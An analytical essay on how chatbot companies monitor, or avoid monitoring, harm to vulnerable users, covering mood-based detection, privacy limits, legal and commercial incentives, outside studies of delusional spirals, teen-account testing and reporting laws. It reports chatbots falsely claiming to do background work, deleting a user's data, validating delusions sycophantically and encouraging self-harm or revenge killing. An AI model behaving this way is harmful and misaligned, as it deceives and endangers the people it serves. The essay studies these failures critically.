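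Conversations in which the mood fell were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred, and ChatGPT kept describing a different earthquake. In another, ChatGPT misread an ambiguous request and supplied code that deleted all of a user's data. A third user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background but could not do. ChatGPT had made a similar but more serious false claim to Brooks.

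Doubling the odds is useful for finding common faults but much less useful for finding rare ones. If 1% of all conversations contain some violation, staff who read 1,000 conversations with falling moods would find 20 violations instead of 10. If a particular failure occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000 and its odds also double, they would probably find none.

In OpenAI's tests, the method reproduced known differences between models from conversation text alone, such as GPT-5's cooler tone and fewer untrue statements compared with GPT-4o. On conversations labelled by human experts, GPT-5 found real faults more reliably and with fewer false alarms than the older reasoning models o3 and o1. But those conversations included a higher proportion of bad ones than ordinary traffic does, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged conversations in real use.

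Sheahan concludes that even o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough for this work. That fairly excuses OpenAI for not using the method before April 2025. It would not excuse a failure to search for specific problems such as suicide, because simpler classifiers could already do that.

None of the seven examples Sheahan describes involves a delusion, and the method seems likely to miss many delusions. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not published a test of the method. A person who is coming to believe he has a cosmic mission feels better and better, so a search for falling moods would miss him. In *Who's in Charge?*, users who appeared to have adopted a false belief continued to rate their conversations favourably, which supports the inference. Brooks's mood presumably fell when he realised he had been deceived, so the search would have found him only then, when he was already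 writing to customer support.

The method is more likely to catch delusions that are frightening. To catch others, OpenAI could also look for moods that rise unusually fast or stay high for days, especially if the person is sleeping little or chatting for many hours. Most people in a very good mood are well, so this search would produce many false alarms. It would be better used to choose conversations for a second model to read than to decide whom to contact.

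### What privacy rules out

The mood search covers only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Users who opt out may differ from those who don't. Someone who believes the government is watching him has an obvious reason to turn off data sharing, so the sample may contain too few people with that delusion. A company can't correct for this without looking at the conversations it has promised not to use.

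Deleted chats create another gap in monitoring. A teenager who hides suicidal thoughts from his parents may delete the conversation every night. A real-time classifier can score his messages as he writes them, but once the company has erased them, nobody can study how the chatbot behaved over several weeks. Keeping deleted chats for safety research would close this gap, but it would also break the company's promise to erase the chats that other users delete.

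Use by business customers is even harder to monitor. By default, OpenAI does not use their conversations to improve its models, and firms that put their own documents into a chatbot have good reason to insist on that. When another company builds a companion app on OpenAI's technology, as Replika once did, that company deals with the users and is best placed to notice when one of them is deteriorating. OpenAI may see the messages but know nothing about the person who wrote them.

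Many people also object to strangers reading what they tell a chatbot. OpenAI tries to remove personal details before conversations reach the contractors Cox describes, but it acknowledges that some sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. One person who works with the ChatGPT conversations didn't think users would imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing them. If people learn that a human may read their worst thoughts, some may stop confiding in the chatbot or move to an app with weaker safeguards.

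Acting on what a reviewer reads also carries risks. Alex Taylor, who was 35, had come to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. In April 2025 his father called the police, hoping to get him a psychiatric evaluation. Nolan writes that Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife and that they shot him dead. A reviewer with only a transcript would have much less information than Taylor's father, who knew him and was there. This supports OpenAI's decision in 2025 not to refer self-harm cases to the police.

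Privacy limits what a company can do for one person much more than what it can learn about its product. OpenAI could study delusions the way *Who's in Charge?* studied disempowerment, using language models to read the conversations of users who allow it, so that no employee would have to read them. OpenAI would not have learned from this method that Allan Brooks needed help, but it could have learned that ChatGPT was telling people like him that they had changed mathematics.

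## Incentives against looking

In spring 2025 OpenAI had classifiers that could identify conversations like Allan Brooks's, but it was not using them to search for users in trouble. A company may avoid such a search because the behaviour it would find is good for business, because a written finding can end up in court, or because nobody has the job of acting on the result. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Employees have described the commercial pressure at OpenAI in some detail, but the clearest evidence of lawyers interfering with research comes from Meta and concerns social media rather than chatbots.

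### Return rates and the Code Orange memo

OpenAI used to judge its work by whether a demonstration impressed people. In early 2023, Nick Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected, asking why usage mattered. OpenAI later bought the firm and hired thousands of people, many from large technology companies that aim to keep users at a screen. By April 2025, return rates mattered enough to help get HH approved despite some testers' doubts.

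The pressure grew after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, because some users found the safer model cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", which meant that ChatGPT could be a friend again. Customers could soon choose a personality for it, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

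The numbers don't support the conclusion that OpenAI was trying to profit from dependent people. Suppose ChatGPT had 400 million daily users at the time, so the goal meant adding 20 million. OpenAI's estimates of weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning or emotional reliance add up to about 3 million, and fewer after allowing for overlap. Many of them must already have been using ChatGPT every day, but even if none had been and all of them had started, they would have supplied less than a sixth of the increase. Subscribers also pay the same fee however long they talk, while OpenAI has to pay for the computing power behind each reply, so someone who chats for 14 hours a day is expensive to serve.

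Companies have a commercial incentive not to look for harm to vulnerable users, because the features that harm them are popular with other users. Tens of millions of people may enjoy a chatbot that is warm, agrees with them and ends every reply with a question, and come to no harm. A company that measured the harm to the rest might feel obliged to remove those features. OpenAI may also have intended users to feel close to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* describes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction.

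Yet OpenAI measured more around the time of the memo. In late October it published estimates of how many users were in distress, and in November it made its tests for mental health and emotional reliance standard for new models. GPT-5.1 Instant, the first model released under that rule, did slightly worse than its predecessor on both tests. These small declines don't prove that the push for growth made the model less safe. But if commercial pressure had any effect that autumn, it probably influenced what OpenAI was willing to release rather than whether it looked for problems.

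### What a written finding does in court

Before an American civil trial, each side has to hand over relevant documents, including emails and internal research. A study that finds harm can therefore become evidence against the company that paid for it, though how much it matters depends on the kind of claim.

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could foresee. Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 version of the test, a party is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of causing losses of $200 million, and a test that would prevent them costs $1 million. *P* × *L* is $4 million, so the company should have paid for the test. If the company had researched the risk itself, the plaintiff would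 find *P* much easier to prove. But the court asks what a reasonable company would have expected, so a company that never checked can still lose.

Under product liability rules that many states follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a company must warn of dangers it knew or should have known about. Courts expect a manufacturer to know as much as an expert in its field. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court added that a manufacturer has a duty to test its products. A company that says it never studied a danger may therefore be admitting fault.

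Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her son Sewell, who had become dependent on Character.AI's chatbots, took his own life. She argued that the design was unsafe for minors. The court refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it, along with similar suits by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury decided what Character.AI had known.

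Under strict liability, AI companies would have to pay for harm regardless of what they knew or how careful they were, so they couldn't use ignorance as a defence. John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposes strict liability. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he argues that courts can't know enough to foresee the consequences, and that it could discourage AI systems that do far more good than harm.

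Consumer protection laws forbid companies to deceive their customers, so a company takes a legal risk when its internal files contradict its public assurances. New Mexico accused Meta of presenting Facebook and Instagram as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that jurors saw many of Meta's internal messages and reports on child safety. Meta's lawyer replied that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards, and that it "did not deceive anyone" (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*, 2026). The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The court later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for young people's mental health, according to the New Mexico Department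 of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

The evidence in that case included tests showing that a product Meta had not yet released didn't protect children from exploitation, as Axios reported during the trial. A careful company should test a product before release, but here the results also became evidence for the other side.

Avoiding research gives only partial protection against such claims. New Mexico's supreme court ruled in *Stevenson v. Louis Dreyfus* (1991) that a company knowingly misleads people if it would have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that deliberate ignorance can also count as knowledge when someone believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who cancels a study because he expects bad results might meet that description.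 If he never thought of the study, he would not, but his company could still be negligent. The difference can be worth a lot of money, because many states reserve punitive damages for something like conscious disregard of a danger.

An example with invented numbers shows when a company is better off financially not knowing about a fault in its chatbot. Suppose the fault is serious, and losing the resulting lawsuits would cost the company $500 million.

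| What the company does | Chance of losing | Expected legal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 10% | $50 million |
| Looks and does nothing | 30% | $150 million |
| Looks and fixes the fault | 2% | $10 million |

Looking for the fault and fixing it saves the company $40 million in expected legal costs. If the company cares only about money, it should look if the study and the fix would cost less than that, including any lost users, and otherwise not look at all. The legal incentive not to look is therefore strongest when the harmful behaviour is also popular, because fixing it would lose more users.

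### Meta's lawyers and Character.AI's contracts

The best evidence that lawyers have interfered with research is in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion*, which Judge Yvonne Williams issued in October 2025. It concerns four internal Meta documents from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced many lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers were, because government investigators could use them. In the third, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

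Conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential, but not if the client wants help with a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Judge Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, though she did not decide whether it had. She ordered Meta to hand over the documents. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

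Not all judges have agreed with Williams. In January 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026). In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's order, finding no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the decision is not a full endorsement of her order.

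Some caution about what goes into company documents is ordinary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which took Meta's side, cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. A lawyer who tells a researcher not to exaggerate is doing his job, but removing a finding keeps executives from seeing something they may need to know. Removing it can also backfire, because the messages about the advice are now evidence.

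In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother said Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration under terms that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. If courts enforced such terms, a company would have almost no financial reason to find out whether it was harming users.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it released a product it knew to be unsafe and put growth ahead of guardrails, according to CompliancePoint's *Kentucky AG Sues AI Chatbot Company*. Character.AI told The Record it was disappointed that the state had chosen to sue after months of talks. A less redacted version of the complaint became public in October. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the complaint describes chatbots that allegedly encouraged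 users to starve and injure themselves in 2025. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added safeguards. Conversations like these would prove what the chatbots wrote, but to prove that the company knew, Kentucky also has to show who at the company saw them or what else had warned its staff.

Employees of the chatbot startup feared for the children using its chatbots before Google struck a $2.7 billion deal with the company in August 2024, according to The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup*. Futurism's *On Deaf Ears* points out that researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory had already published a paper on the risks of chatbots like these, though this does not prove that the executives who negotiated the deal had read it.

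### Findings without an owner

OpenAI had its first argument about emotionally dependent users in 2020, when Krueger and others objected to letting the companion app Replika use the company's language model. Use of the app had boomed during the pandemic. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

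OpenAI's 2021 ban on adult content covered sex but not the dependence described in the forum posts. The Bing episode in 2023 started another internal discussion, about how models might manipulate people. Still, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT when it introduced a more human-sounding voice in May 2024. At a livestreamed demonstration, the voice became so flirtatious that OpenAI cut the sound. Outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended.

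ChatGPT's voice mode led OpenAI's safety researchers to begin a study with the MIT Media Lab. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,076 users in November 2024 and used classifiers to label more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. They compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, defined as anyone among the 1,000 most active voice users on a given day. Even among the roughly 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never had conversations containing a given emotional sign, such as pet names. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a few people.

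The study also included a randomised trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days; 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). This made nine groups, and about 109 people finished in each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

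On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised less. These changes may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot and the time of year could have had the same effect. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but this advantage faded with heavier use. The heaviest users were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and compulsive use.

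The trial can't show that heavy use caused these problems, because participants chose how long to talk. Those who had less social contact at the start used ChatGPT slightly more. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change (0.217² ≈ 0.047).

Colleagues who called the study too small and not rigorous had a point, but its limits also suggest that it may have understated the danger. The heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, while Brooks averaged about 14 hours. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI later estimated for its weekly users, a group of 981 would be expected to include fewer than one such person. And 61% of the recruits did not finish, perhaps including some who were doing badly.

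In March 2025, Phang and colleagues warned that effects on a small group of intense users could disappear in averages or samples from the whole platform, and they urged companies to study those users. About a month later, OpenAI launched HH on the basis of average preferences and return rates.

OpenAI left the researchers' suggestion about breaks aside for months, when it could have tested a break reminder on half of its longest sessions. However, Phang and colleagues believed that users should consent to any experiment on their emotional well-being. That principle is sound, but it makes harm slower to study than popularity, which OpenAI was already measuring in A/B tests. Someone also needed to be responsible for accepting the suggestion, rejecting it with reasons or ordering a better study.

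Senior staff at Meta warned about romantic chatbots. Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not find it "advisable or defensible" to create under-age romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. According to the Reuters report carried by DZRH News, two employees wrote in March 2024 that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls.

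The filing contains nothing written by Zuckerberg. Meta says the documents show him directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-age romantic characters. According to a meeting summary, he wanted looser rules for reasons of "choice and non-censorship", so the documents don't prove a commercial motive. But they show that even the head of child safety policy may be unable to stop a product if someone else makes the decision.

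OpenAI's Sam Altman announced erotic conversations for adults in October 2025, and the company planned to ask a new council of outside experts how the feature might affect users' well-being. When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, all the members objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They expected that the feature would encourage unhealthy dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. One feared that it could become a "sexy suicide coach".

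OpenAI kept developing the feature but postponed it several times. In March it said it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. NDTV, also citing the Journal, gives competing priorities, internal caution and unsolved technical problems as reasons for the delays. The advisers may have contributed to the caution, but OpenAI consulted them only after announcing the feature.

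### The case against the incentive explanation

Much of this has a more innocent explanation, which is that few cases of chatbot-related delusions had come to light before March 2025. That is a weaker excuse for missing dependence, because Replika's users had described it five years earlier.

In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people sought him out afterwards to say how much the work mattered, and that some offered to help. Their response makes a company-wide policy of not looking for failures less likely, though it doesn't rule out commercial pressure from above.

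Fear of creating evidence is a particularly poor explanation for OpenAI's conduct. Adam Raine's parents sued the company in August 2025, and by the end of October it had published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent, which any plaintiff could quote. If it had mainly feared written findings, it should have measured less or kept the results to itself. The lawsuit may even have encouraged the research, since a company already in court benefits from showing that it takes care.

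OpenAI's October post fits Adler's warning that companies prefer to publish what reflects well on them. As Raicu points out, OpenAI used the post's subtitle to advertise a 65% to 80% reduction in bad replies. It also published the August version of GPT-5's poor score on delusions only alongside the much better score of the model that replaced it. When a company reveals a fault only after fixing it, users don't know about the fault while they are most at risk.

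But companies have published some unflattering results without a solution. OpenAI published its study with MIT months before it acted on the suggestion about breaks, and in August 2026 it disclosed GPT-5.6 Sol's decline on self-harm, though it also cited reassuring results from its online trials. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, reported that users gave potentially disempowering conversations above-average ratings and that these conversations had become more common. Adler's point therefore holds only as a tendency, and outsiders cannot count the studies that companies did not publish.

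Anthropic operates in the same market and under the same laws as OpenAI, so a company can look despite these incentives. But Anthropic may have had less to lose. Software development made up about 40% of Claude's conversations in that study, and programmers are unlikely to leave if the chatbot becomes less affectionate.

Lawsuits have also made it more expensive not to look, as the $942 million judgment against Meta in New Mexico shows. But large penalties deter only companies that can pay them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when it was struggling to earn money and had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Two days later, state attorneys general alleged in a court notice that it had marketed its chatbots as harmless "despite knowing" that they posed serious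 risks (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The coalition of 40 wants any sale to include protections for children and consumers (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). A bankrupt company has little reason to pay for a study of the harm it has done, so a buyer may investigate only if the terms of the sale require it.

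## How outsiders find what companies do not

A chatbot company has a user's messages but rarely learns what happened to him. His family knows whether he stopped sleeping, lost his job or went to hospital. If he dies, his relatives may be the first people to read the whole conversation, as Adam Raine's parents did. The company could read it too, but it would have to pick that conversation out of millions without knowing what happened to the user.

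Journalists can connect cases that reach a company as unrelated complaints. A woman who believes she talks to spirits and a man who believes he has broken the internet with a formula don't seem to have the same problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries brought together nearly 50 such crises, in which nine people were hospitalized and three died, and this made it hard to dismiss any one of them as a freak event. They also interviewed OpenAI's staff, so they could compare what users went through in spring 2025 with what the company was deciding in the same weeks. Probably few people inside OpenAI knew about both.

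Support groups meet people who have recovered enough to explain what happened. The Human Line Project collects accounts through a form on its website and, with people's consent, passes on their chat logs after removing identifying details. Much of the research on real cases depends on the project. It supplied all the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied and some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, and *DelusionEval* probably draws on many of the same people. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their samples were separate.

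### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore and colleagues recruited participants between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey, public announcements and word of mouth. Journalists referred some people after checking the real events behind their chats. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so the study describes what happens in a delusional spiral but can't show how common these spirals are.

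A team that included a psychiatrist read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. A Google model then labelled every message. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a test sample. The researchers also read every message the model had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels but only 82 of the 133 violent ones.

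When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed them to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. It did worse with violent thoughts, which it discouraged in 16.7% of cases and encouraged in 33.3%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently by confusing the two figures.) When one user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend, the chatbot suggested he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards. These percentages come from about 150 messages, and a few people may have written most of them.

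The logs also show why a company might miss a spiral that a relative would recognise. They contain 4,761 conversations averaging 82 messages, but half had 14 messages or fewer. A company that examined only the longest conversations would have skipped most of them. Someone reading the whole history would see the same belief return day after day.

Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This may be because people who are already attached to the chatbot write such messages and stay longer.

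### 185 accounts of harm

Morrin and colleagues studied accounts submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. Of 237 responses, 185 had enough detail to use. Affected people wrote 95 of these 185, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. A pair of raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third person settled disagreements.

The raters found clear signs of delusion in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine people had been hospitalized, 16 of them involuntarily, and 31 had lost a job. Four accounts from relatives or others described a suicide. The median age was 35, and 13 of the people were under 18.

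The two groups of writers noticed different things.

| Mentioned in the account | Affected people | Relatives and others |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Relatives saw how the user's life changed, and the user knew what the chatbot had written, so a company that hears from only one of them is likely to miss part of what happened. But the relatives and users were mostly describing different cases, and the relatives' cases may have been more severe. The form for relatives also asked directly about isolation, which probably explains part of the largest gap between the two groups' reports.

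Only 55 accounts mentioned seeing a health professional, but doctors can also find cases themselves. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Doctors can confirm a diagnosis, which neither study could do, but they see only patients who seek treatment or are brought in by others.

### Testers posing as teenagers

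Watchdogs can test chatbots without waiting for someone to be harmed. They can open accounts, pretend to be children in trouble and check whether the product does what the company promised. They can also put the same questions to competing products. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect young people, although they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide.

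OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT's teenage accounts that summer, so it repeated the same prompts after the launch and published the comparison in October as *ChatGPT for Teens*. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 on accounts registered to a 13-year-old.

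| ChatGPT's reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, professional or other medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

The three-point fall in the second row could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance. For prompts about depression, the rate fell from 63% to 3%. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen mode may not be the cause. The institute did not measure how well its testers agreed when they scored replies.

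ChatGPT refused sexual role play and generally did not help with self-harm or eating disorders, and the clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. But only 13% of its crisis replies after the launch contained a question, down from almost all of them before. The earlier questions had often checked whether the teenager was safe at that moment.

Testing the whole product also revealed a problem that a test of the model alone would miss. Late in a conversation in which the tester described hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT showed two replies and asked which one the user preferred. OpenAI was apparently collecting preference data from a user who, as far as it could tell, was a psychotic teenager.

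The dispute is mainly about parental alerts. The testers opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent's account received an alert. Older accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four alerts in all. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour of the disclosure.

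OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and then added this to its help page. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company called the findings inaccurate because most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. The institute replied that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer, but it did not say how many. If only five accounts had been ready and none produced an alert, that result would be consistent with a system that sends alerts up to 45% of the time. Still, parents hadn't known about the delay either, and they learned of it because of the test.

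Fried (2026) reports OpenAI's other answers in *Not safe for kids*. The testers told ChatGPT for seven days that the user of an adult account was 13, but this did not trigger its protections for teenagers. OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the testers may have stopped too soon. It also says its larger-scale data show more hotline information reaching users under 18. But the number of teenagers in crisis who use ChatGPT may have risen too, so the increase doesn't establish whether ChatGPT catches a larger share of crises.

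### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can count the people who were harmed, but not how many had similar conversations and were fine. ChatGPT appears in 126 of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, and Character.AI in 15. If ChatGPT had 900 million users and Character.AI 20 million, ChatGPT would have 0.14 reports per million users and Character.AI 0.75, about five times the rate. This comparison would still be unreliable, because news coverage of ChatGPT may have encouraged its users to come forward.

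The reported cases are also a skewed sample, because they leave out people who died without leaving a readable chat log and people who still believe what the chatbot told them. Reporters found nearly 50 crises, while OpenAI estimates that 560,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of those people came to harm. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. OpenAI's estimate doesn't contradict those studies, because it counts only people who show signs in a given week, not everyone who is prone to delusions.

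Outsiders usually report problems late. Moore and colleagues published their study in March 2026, a month after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model used in most of the chats they studied. Morrin and colleagues published in September. The test of ChatGPT for Teens came out much faster, seven weeks after launch, but it could cover only problems that the testers had thought to act out.

Many of these outsiders also depend partly on money from the companies they study. Moore and colleagues received a gift from OpenAI, two of the researchers behind the 185 accounts have OpenAI funding for other work, and ABC News notes that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews. None of them seems to have been lenient toward ChatGPT, but a company that disliked the results could stop funding them.

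Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised data on harm with independent researchers and health authorities. They want the data to include borderline cases, in which a conversation looked worrying but nobody reported harm. Such data would give outsiders the comparison they lack, and might let them notice a dangerous update before families do.

### Where someone can report a harmed user

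Someone who wants to warn a chatbot company can click thumbs down or write to customer support. When Allan Brooks wrote to support, he got advice about changing the name ChatGPT called him. Researchers may also be able to report problems through a bug bounty. Many software companies use these programs to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems in March 2026.

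OpenAI's list of accepted problems covers AI agents that attackers can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's secrets, and ways around account restrictions. Harm to a distressed user is not on the list. OpenAI says it may consider other flaws case by case if they create "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek reports that the top reward is $7,500, for serious problems that a researcher can reproduce consistently. OpenAI pays up to $50,000, through a separate private programme, for a prompt that defeats its safeguards on biology.

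Some failures with vulnerable users could meet these conditions. GPT-5.1 answered one dangerous question about suicide directly in 81 of 100 attempts, so anyone could reproduce that failure, and OpenAI could train the model to stop. A delusional spiral is much harder to submit, because nobody can reproduce three weeks of conversation between one man and a chatbot that remembers him, and fixing the problem may mean retraining the model. The rules also suit engineers, who are used to reporting faults this way, whereas a mother who finds a failure in her son's chat log would probably not think of it as a bug.

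Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in March 2025, the same month Sam Altman received the strange emails. They want AI companies to accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not just security holes, and to promise not to sue or ban researchers who look for them in good faith. People reporting a flaw would use a standard form to record details such as the system, the flaw's severity and the people it affects. A shared centre would pass each report to every company whose models might have the same flaw.

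That last idea especially suits sycophancy, since several companies' models have encouraged delusions. A shared report about one company's model could have prompted the others to test their own. However, the proposal is mainly for people who test AI systems. To be useful to families, it would also need a simple form and someone to answer reports who knows how to talk to a person in distress.

Public databases of AI incidents don't fill this gap, because they often rely on news reports. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) summarises an article about seven lawsuits filed in California that November. A database built this way won't include a case that no journalist or lawyer has taken up.

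### What companies must report by law

Drug makers in the United States must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the regulator within 15 days, even if it affected only one patient and they doubt the drug caused it. American laws on AI require much less of companies when a chatbot may have harmed one person.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots but may well include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Companies must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring at-risk users to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report their procedures and the number of referrals they made to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year.

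The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety because it counts only the crises that the company detected. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 1,000 suicidal users. One refers 900 of them to a crisis line and the other refers 300. The second has missed 700 people, but its report shows fewer crises. The companies also don't have to report deaths, delusions or dependence. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the law still relies on them to find out what went wrong.

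SB 53, another California law in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". It defines these mostly in terms of catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also come from a listed source, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

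One user's suicide would therefore almost never count. Fifty-one suicides after 51 separate conversations would not count either, because they would not be a single incident and would not come from a listed source. The law does count a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, even if only one person is hurt. But a chatbot that agrees with a delusional user is usually behaving as it was trained to, so a company could easily argue that it never lost control.

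New York's RAISE Act, which was revised to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include a single death or serious harm to one person's health if the AI system directly or indirectly led to it.

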